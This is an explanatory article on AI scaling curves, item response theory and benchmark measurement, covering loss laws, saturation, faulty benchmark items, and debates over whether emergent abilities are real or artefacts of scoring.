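# Accuracy scaling curves and ability scales: measuring how AI improves with size and training

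## What a scaling curve plots and how an accuracy score is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task, called an item, is marked separately, and a model's aggregate accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly. A scaling curve plots a measure of performance, often aggregate accuracy, against the model's size, the computation its developer used to train it, or simply its release date. Forecasters fit these curves to existing models and extend them to predict how future models will perform.

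Some of these curves climb and then level off, while others stay near the bottom of the chart for several model sizes and then rise sharply. A score can level off or jump even when the model's underlying ability does not. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size to predict images piece by piece, and the improvement in prediction levelled off. When they trained the same models further to classify images, the classification results kept improving smoothly with size, past the point where the prediction curve had bent. Someone who saw only the prediction curve would have concluded that larger models had little left to gain.

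### Loss and the law that it follows

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size, N, is the number of parameters. The amount of training text, D, is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, so any two of these quantities roughly determine the third. They exclude from N the parameters that only encode tokens and their positions, because the trends are cleaner without them.

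In pre-training, a language model learns from raw text by predicting the next token. To measure how well it predicts, researchers take text the model has not seen and average the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. This average is the pre-training loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69; at a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. Researchers don't need an answer key to calculate the loss, because the text itself contains the correct tokens.

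Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls as a power law in parameters, data or compute when the other two are not in short supply. They recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

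A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind. The usual form for compute, in the notation of Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, is

L = αC^(−β) + γ

where L is the loss and C the training compute. The coefficient α sets the height of the curve and depends on the units in which C is counted. The exponent β sets how fast the loss falls. The constant γ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes: text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model of it would often be unsure of the next word.

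This formula implies diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted no γ, put the exponent for compute at about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. If the loss above the floor starts at 1.00, three successive tenfold increases reduce it by 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. On a linear compute axis, the curve seems to flatten almost immediately. With γ subtracted and logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line. The same training runs can therefore look stalled or steady depending on the axes.

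The floor is an uncertain estimate. Henighan and colleagues could fit a value of γ for images and video but could not obtain a meaningful one for natural language from the largest models of the time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) omits the term from its main model, in part because plausible values were hard to estimate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text in one setting, where the best model it cites had reached 0.638. The gap of 0.045 shows how much that model has left to learn only if the extrapolated floor is accurate.

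Within these limits the law has predicted loss well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, the company used the fit to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. By OpenAI's own account, the prediction was accurate. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it remains unclear why loss follows a power law, so the formula is an observed regularity that has held so far.

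### Accuracy as an average over items

Most people care less about a model's loss than about how well it does on downstream tasks, the ones it faces after training. To predict accuracy on those tasks from compute, forecasters commonly add a second fitted curve, from loss to accuracy. Accuracy is calculated quite differently from loss.

On a single run through a benchmark, each item scores 1 or 0 and the accuracy is the mean. Behind each mark stands a probability that this model answers this item correctly. The expected accuracy is the mean of those probabilities:

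expected accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The items averaged into one score can differ a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their Chinchilla model on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its accuracy averaged 67.6% but was above 90% on four of the subjects.

To reason about such mixtures one needs a rule for how the chance of success depends on the model and on the item. The simplest in common use comes from educational testing. It belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models in which success depends on the gap between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item, and its name is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model:

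P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the ability of the model, and z is the difficulty of the item. When θ equals z, the exponential is 1 and P is one half, so a model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. P depends only on the difference between θ and z. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the probabilities, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

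If a model with ability 2 attempts three items of difficulty 0, 2 and 4, the gaps between ability and difficulty are 2, 0 and −2. The formula gives success probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, which average 50%. A weaker model, with ability 0, has the same gaps on three easier items of difficulty −2, 0 and 2, so its probabilities and average are also the same.

| | Items of difficulty 0, 2, 4 | Items of difficulty −2, 0, 2 |
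|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 2 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12: average 50% | 0.98, 0.88, 0.50: average 79% |
| Model with ability 0 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.02: average 21% | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12: average 50% |

A score of 50% could come from either model until we know which items were on the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a real score. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but nobody can use that average to estimate its chance of solving a particular problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard. The paper describes aggregate scores as a function of both the benchmark and the system.

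The mixture of items also affects how much the score changes when the model improves. Suppose the model's ability rises from 2 to 4. On the items of difficulty 0, 2 and 4, its average score rises from 50% to 79%. On a benchmark where every item has difficulty 2, the same improvement raises its score from 50% to 88%. A forecaster who compared the two slopes might think the model tested on the second benchmark had improved faster.

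OpenAI's other forecast for GPT-4 was on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and it treated problems of different difficulty separately. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate within each group. The forecasts were close except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI also noted that performance on a single problem can occasionally get worse with scale, which cannot happen in the logistic model if ability rises steadily.

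The values of θ and z in the worked case are invented. Analysts can't observe θ or z for real models, so they either estimate both from a table of which models got which items right or, as Zhou and colleagues do, rate each item's demands against a written rubric.

### Log-odds, and why accuracy has no constant unit

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(P / (1 − P)). A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a chance of 88% has log-odds of about 2. Applied to the logistic model, the definition makes the exponential disappear:

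ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − z

One more unit of ability thus adds one unit of log-odds on every item, easy or hard, but how much accuracy it adds depends on the model's current chance of success. Starting from even odds on an item, successive unit steps raise that chance from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, which are gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points. The gains shrink because the curve has slope P(1 − P), which is greatest at one half and falls towards zero at both ends. A model that almost always gets an item right has little room to improve on it, and a model that finds an item far too hard will still usually fail it after a small improvement.

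Testing specialists worked out the consequences for human test-takers long ago. Wright observes in *Thinking with Raw Scores* that a ten-point band of scores near 100% covers five times as much of the ability range as a ten-point band around 50%. *Raw Score Nonlinearity Obscures Growth* describes children's test results in which the same ten-point raw-score gain was four times larger, in linear units, for high-ability children than for low-ability ones.

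Converting each model's aggregate accuracy to log-odds corrects a benchmark curve only if all the items are equally difficult. On any single item, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by the same amount as ability, but this doesn't hold for accuracy averaged over items of different difficulty. In the worked case, when ability rises from 2 to 4, average accuracy rises from 50% to 79%, and the log-odds of that average rise only from 0 to 1.3.

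Units of log-odds are equal in the sense that each one multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. But going from 2 to 3 may take more or less effort than going from 0 to 1, and may be more or less useful.

### Parameters, compute and release date

The shape of a scaling curve depends on whether its horizontal axis shows parameters, training tokens or compute. For example, Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, was trained with the same compute but has 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

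Plotted against parameter count, these two points make a falling line, because the model with four times as many parameters scores 7.6 points lower. A parameter axis is suitable for showing how size affects accuracy only if the models have similar data and training methods, or if the analyst has corrected for the differences. Size also matters because a smaller model costs less to run per answer.

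Against training compute, the same two models sit one above the other, and the gap between them is a matter of how the budget was split. The compute axis answers the question of what a given outlay on training buys, provided that developers split it in a consistent way. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss with separate terms for the two ingredients,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where E is the irreducible loss and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The law in C alone is a path across this surface. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, report that frontier laboratories almost always follow such a path, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, when they project a large run. They also find that the separate terms err by several percent where size and data are badly out of proportion, because the benefit of each depends somewhat on the other. And training compute leaves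 out whatever a model spends while answering. Truong and colleagues treat that under a different law, in which the success rate rises with the number of attempts per question.

Plotting accuracy against release date shows how good the field's best models are at a given time. In forecasts from 2021 that Hoffmann and colleagues cite, 73 forecasters on average expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the later figure in March 2022, more than a year early, with no more compute than Gopher and a quarter of the parameters. A trend over time combines the effects of bigger budgets, more data and better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tries to separate these effects by fitting loss with the year as a separate variable alongside parameters and data, so that a later model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can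 have a lower predicted loss. A forecaster who extends a plain date trend assumes that growth in budgets and data and improvement in methods will together continue as before.

Undisclosed information can limit the choice of axis. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders can plot it accurately by date but need their own estimates to plot it by size or compute.

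## Saturation: why accuracy stops registering progress

A benchmark score saturates when it is so close to its practical ceiling that it no longer reflects further improvement. This can happen for three reasons. Accuracy can't go above 100%. Some items have a wrong answer in the key, or no answer at all, so even a perfect model would score less than 100%. And many benchmarks contain too few hard items to tell strong models apart. At the bottom of the scale, lucky guesses similarly hide the progress of weak models.

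### How a score runs out of room

Suppose that five successive models have abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under the logistic model, their expected accuracy depends on the items as follows:

| Ability θ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items of difficulty 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| The same items, 5% of them broken | 48% | 69% | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| Items of difficulty 4 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
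| The same items, with four answer options | 26% | 29% | 34% | 45% | 63% |

The last model scores only 3 points higher than the one before it on the easy items, but 23 points higher on the hard items. Progress seems to be slowing if we look only at the first row and speeding up if we look only at the third, even though the five models are equally spaced.

In the second row, 5% of the easy items are broken and the grader always marks them wrong. The score is 0.95 times the accuracy on the sound items, so it can't pass 95%. The best model scores 93%, so it appears to fail one item in fifteen, but it fails fewer than one in fifty of the sound items.

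Most benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and the mix determines how soon the score flattens. With equal numbers of each, the five models would average 26, 39, 50, 61 and 74%, close to a straight line. With 90 easy items and 10 hard ones, the best model would already average 93%. Another unit of ability would then add 3.3 points, 2.3 of them from the ten hard items. But ten items are too few to measure the gain on them reliably, because luck alone typically changes the difference between two models by about two items.

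Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found this pattern in competition mathematics around the time of GPT-5. Publicly available models solved more than 95% of the problems rated 5 or lower for difficulty, so those problems no longer separated them. GPT-5 solved more than 67% of the problems rated 6 or 7, and it solved each of them at least once in four tries. Certain experimental models did better still, solving every problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad except one, which was rated 9.

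On multiple-choice items, a model that knows nothing still scores above zero. If it picks the right option by luck with probability c, the logistic model becomes

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

The last row of the table uses c = 0.25, for questions with four options. The first step in ability, from 0 to 1, raises accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 points without guessing. The loss is small, but lucky guesses also add a lot of noise. To detect this step at two standard errors, with one answer per item, a tester would need about 3,300 items instead of 300. Subtracting the expected share of lucky guesses corrects the average but doesn't remove the noise. Zhou and colleagues rate every item in their collection for unguessability, from 0 when the question gives the answer away to 100 for a good open-ended question.

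Accuracy can also flatten within a single training run. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tracked the open model OLMo2-7B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Over the last 30% of training, the model's accuracy on 500 random items fluctuated around the same level, but an estimate of its ability that accounted for each item's difficulty rose steadily to the end.

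The two curves use different items as well as different units, because Hofmann and colleagues picked items to suit the model's level at each point when estimating ability. They tested the two changes separately on six models and six benchmarks. With 500 items, the average rank correlation between training progress and score was 0.79 for accuracy on random items, 0.85 for ability on random items and 0.88 for ability on picked items. Most of the improvement at that size came from the change of unit, but with ten items nearly all of it came from the choice of items.

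### Faulty items as a ceiling

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, made up of research-level problems. The model submits its answer as a short program, and a grader checks the result automatically. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 98%.

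Epoch corrected the benchmark between those two scores. QbitAI reports that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to screen the problems before mathematicians checked the suspect ones. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, v2, came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

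The first and last scores in the series therefore come from different tests, but that doesn't account for all of the rise. When Tier 4 came out, all the models together had solved only three of its problems. Even if the 19 faulty problems were impossible to get right, three out of the remaining 31 is only about 10%.

A second reason to doubt the rise is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the 28. However, the difference isn't statistically significant, and GPT-5.4 Pro is an earlier model than Astra.

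How much the faulty problems had lowered scores is harder to determine. Before the audit, Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* based the claim in its title on many pooled runs by several models. Extra runs seemed to add very little, since 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. But a problem with a wrong answer in the key counts as unsolved however many runs are pooled. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected problems in Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Errors in the answer key probably caused some of the old limit, although Fable 5 is also stronger than the models Epoch had pooled.

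An error in a hard problem lowers the scores only of models that could have solved it. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch repaired two problems in January 2026. On one, the grader had rejected correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. On the other, the question was wrong, and after Epoch corrected it, only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it. The two repairs together raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the 48-problem set by about 4 percentage points, while the weaker models gained nothing. Errors like these lower the top end of a scaling curve and make progress look slower than it is.

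Test conditions can also cap scores. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 attempts had connection errors. The grader generally marks such attempts wrong, so Grok 4 could hardly have scored more than 83%, whatever its ability. It scored 2%, so the cap made little difference. For a model at 97.6%, one failed connection would lower the score as much as all its remaining errors. In November 2025, Epoch also gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because a growing number of models were running out.

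The weak point of a programming benchmark is often the tests that check solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. A model edits the code, and automatic tests determine whether the edit works. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that many of the problems models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 problems and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is enough to limit a capable model's score to about 84%.

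A model can sometimes pass a flawed test if it saw the original fix in training and reproduces the details the test requires. OpenAI also found signs of such exposure, so a score above 84% would not be clear evidence of skill. In July 2026, the company reported many faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are bunched together well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, since better methods may yet separate the models again. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, divided it by its standard error, and turned the result into an index:

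S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index is 1 when the five scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap becomes large relative to the noise. It was at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends on how they estimate the noise. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, so a test of 10,000 items is treated as a test of 100 and its standard error is ten times the usual size. When they used the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. A smaller standard error lowers the index, so the usual formula could lower the count of 29 but not raise it. The index also uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from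 stagnation.

Older benchmarks seem more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years, though the trend is not statistically significant. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items. Tests with more items had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula for the standard error includes the number of items.

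Tier 4 can barely separate the best models. Two of its 43 problems are public, which leaves 41 for testing, so a score of 97.6% is 40 out of 41. QbitAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, or 37 out of 41. By the usual formula, the gap of three problems is 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. The set was also too small to rank the leaders when their scores were far from the ceiling. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Epoch noted that this lead wasn't significant.

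Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026, after Astra solved the only problem that no model had solved. For this milestone, a problem counts as solved if any model has solved it in any attempt, so Astra could complete the set and still score 97.6%.

### Harder benchmarks and cleaner ones

The usual response to saturation is a harder benchmark. Epoch's newest is a set of 68 conjectures by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) requires a model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%.

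Astra thus scores 97.6% on one benchmark and 3% on the other, and there is no way to convert one score into the other. To link the two series, a forecaster would need models with middling scores on both, but Astra is near the ceiling of one and the floor of the other. The practical ceiling of the new set is also unknown, because nobody knows how many of the conjectures a model could settle within the budget.

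Some benchmarks are harder only because they bundle easy tasks together. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an item made of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten sums are right. A model that gets 95% of single additions right would get about 60% of these items right, if its mistakes are independent. Bundling gives scores room to rise again because it requires more consistency, although the arithmetic is no harder.

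Removing errors from a benchmark raises the highest score a model can reach without changing what the benchmark tests. But the new scores can't be compared with older ones unless someone reruns the older models. Removing errors also doesn't add harder questions, so the benchmark can still saturate quickly, as Tier 4 did within three months of its repair.

Auditors also tend to examine the items that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This finds overly strict tests but may miss items that give models credit they haven't earned. According to QbitAI, the first solutions on Tier 4 relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. The grader accepted them because it checks only the answer. A statistical check can help find both kinds of suspect item. Hofmann and colleagues looked at items on which the chance of success hardly rises with ability and found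 that many were mislabeled.

### What log-odds can repair

If the benchmark stays as it is, the analyst can still change the axis. These are the five models again, with each accuracy converted to log-odds and a row added for the even mix of easy and hard items:

| Ability θ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items of difficulty 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| The same items, 5% of them broken | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
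| Items of difficulty 4 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| The same items, with four answer options | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Half of difficulty 0, half of difficulty 4 | −1.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

For sound items of equal difficulty with no guessing, the steps are even again, as the logistic model predicts, so the 100% limit no longer distorts the curve.

The other distortions remain in the log-odds. With broken items, the steps still shrink from 0.9 to 0.4, and the log-odds can never exceed 2.9, the value for 95% accuracy. With guessing, the early steps are still tiny. On the mixed benchmark, one unit of ability corresponds to roughly half a unit of log-odds, so the same models would still appear to improve at different rates on two benchmarks with different mixes of items.

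Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale has almost the same effect near the top of the accuracy range, and it has the same problem with broken items. If a model halves its error rate on sound items from 2% to 1%, its total error rate falls only from 6.9% to about 6%.

An analyst who knows that 5% of the items are broken can divide each score by 0.95 before converting it, which restores the even steps. But the estimate of the ceiling has to be accurate. The best model's score of 93.3% converts to an ability of 4.0 with a ceiling of 95%, but to 3.5 with a ceiling of 96% and 4.9 with a ceiling of 94%. In this example, an error of one point in the ceiling can change the estimated ability by almost as much as a whole generation of models.

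Log-odds also become noisy near 100% accuracy, because the conversion stretches small differences there. On the 41 private problems of Tier 4, going from 20 right answers to 21 raises the log-odds by 0.1. Going from 39 to 40 raises them by 0.7, so a single lucky answer near the top can look like a large advance.

A score of 41 out of 41 has infinite log-odds. A model has now reached this score. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that tracks results, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol first with 100%, from a run by Epoch dated 29 September 2026. Statisticians often avoid the infinity by adding a small constant to the counts of right and wrong answers. Adding one half to each gives GPT-6.1 Sol log-odds of 4.4, and adding one gives 3.7, so its place on the chart depends on which constant the analyst chooses.

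## Sudden jumps: change in the model or product of the score

Forecasters need to know why a benchmark curve jumps. If the models really gain an ability all at once, tests on smaller models give no warning of it. If the jump comes from how the benchmark is scored, a finer measure could show the ability growing before the jump.

### Emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a chart, performance stays close to random up to some scale and then rises well above random. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored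 close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the model with 13 billion parameters. The score for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

A flat curve had already misled people. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

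Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower these thresholds. They also suggested that the scoring might cause the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were near random. But they thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right, and the loss curves didn't indicate the scale at which the score would jump.

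### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned this suspicion into an argument. They start from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, then the chance p of getting a token right, which is exp(−loss), rises smoothly too. Now suppose that a correct answer has k tokens and the grader gives credit only if the model gets all of them right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent,

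exact-match accuracy ≈ p^k

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of getting each token right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong tokens | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

On ten-token answers, a rise in per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts exact-match success from 35% to 90%. When per-token accuracy is low, progress is almost invisible. A model that gets 60% of tokens right would score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time, and a researcher could easily conclude that it can't do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few models at the largest sizes, so the steep part of the curve has few points.

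They tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the models improved steadily with size. Separately, they kept exact match but generated many more questions. Every model then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^k predicts. They acknowledge that mistakes on neighbouring tokens aren't really independent, but the approximation was good enough to reproduce the pattern.

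Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under one of two metrics: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics, because if most do, most jumps would appear under them anyway. The rescoring of LaMDA is better evidence. On tasks where its multiple-choice grade jumped, they switched to the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps deliberately in small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, an "ability" suddenly appeared.

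All-or-nothing scoring explains why a score takes off late, but it doesn't fully explain why the rise is steep. Suppose that the loss per answer token is (c/N)^β, where N is the number of parameters and c and β are constants. Then

exact-match accuracy ≈ exp(−k(c/N)^β)

A larger k moves this curve towards bigger models but doesn't change its shape on a logarithmic size axis, which depends only on β. To go from 35% to 90% on ten-token answers, the loss per answer token has to fall about tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010. This takes a model about ten times as large with β = 1, and about 110 times as large with β = 0.5. If the loss fell as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, with an exponent of 0.05 for compute, the same improvement would take more than 10²⁰ times the compute.

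When a score rises steeply within one or two model sizes, the loss on those answers must be falling much faster than the loss on text in general. The scoring rule can't explain this faster fall. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the power law only as an illustration. They conclude that some reported cases of emergent abilities are artefacts of the researcher's choice of metric, but they don't claim that language models can never have such abilities.

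### A threshold in pre-training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found two multiple-choice tests where even a continuous metric didn't show steady progress, which suggests that the metric isn't the whole explanation for sudden jumps. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. For models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets. They plotted each result against pre-training loss instead of size.

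Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

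Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option was also flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this didn't mean that the models had begun to learn the answers. With four options, a model that gives each of them 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that knows nothing but gives 100% to one option at random averages 1.5, so it can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. The models in the study got no better than 0.75 before the threshold. Similarly, the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA show growing knowledge only where the scores are better than those from uniform guessing.

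Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with lower pre-training loss have it and models with higher loss don't. This also accounts for thresholds in model size. If the loss for a fixed amount of training text is E + (N₀/N)^β, where E is the irreducible loss, it reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀ / (η − E)^(1/β)

A model with fewer parameters than this stays at chance unless its developer lowers the loss another way, such as by training on more text. The 2.2 figure applies only to this tokenizer and this mix of text, because losses from different training corpora aren't directly comparable.

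The result refutes the claim that continuous metrics always turn a jump into steady improvement. It doesn't affect the GPT-3 arithmetic results, which concern long answers. Du and colleagues also didn't apply a continuous measure to GSM8K. Performance began to climb gradually at the threshold, so the curve has a bend there rather than a step.

Ability may be improving even when a continuous measure is flat. In the logistic model, the chance of success on a hard four-option item stays barely above 25% until ability comes close to the item's difficulty. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty separates the two groups of datasets. RACE, a reading test, has much the same format as MMLU, but its questions come with the passage that contains the answer, and models improved on it from the start.

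### Items that models begin to solve together

The difficulty of individual items can produce a jump even if ability rises evenly. To describe this, the logistic model needs one more number, the item's discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − z)))

With a = 1 this is the Rasch model. The next table gives the average accuracy of five evenly spaced models on three benchmarks.

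| Ability θ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All difficulties at 0, a = 4 | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| All difficulties at 0, a = 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Difficulties evenly spaced from −4 to 4, a = 4 | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |

Average accuracy jumps only when the items are both sharp and similar in difficulty. When ability rises from −1 to 1, accuracy on the first benchmark rises from 2% to 98%. On the third, the same models improve only from 37.5% to 62.5%, although each item is just as sharp. Each model passes a few more items than the one before, and the individual jumps average out into a gentle slope. Discrimination hardly matters on a benchmark like this, where the two figures would be 38% and 62% with a = 1.

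All-or-nothing scoring can make an item sharp. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 73%, the log-odds rise by one unit and the odds increase by a factor of 2.7. Its chance of getting ten tokens all right rises from 0.1% to 4.4%, and those odds increase by a factor of about 47. Over this range, the ten-token item behaves like one with a discrimination of almost 4. A benchmark of three-digit sums scored this way also has items of similar difficulty, so we should expect accuracy on it to rise abruptly.

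### Splitting a benchmark by difficulty

An average can also stay flat when gains on some items cancel losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Even with this continuous score, the average was flat up to about 3 × 10²² operations of training compute and then rose sharply.

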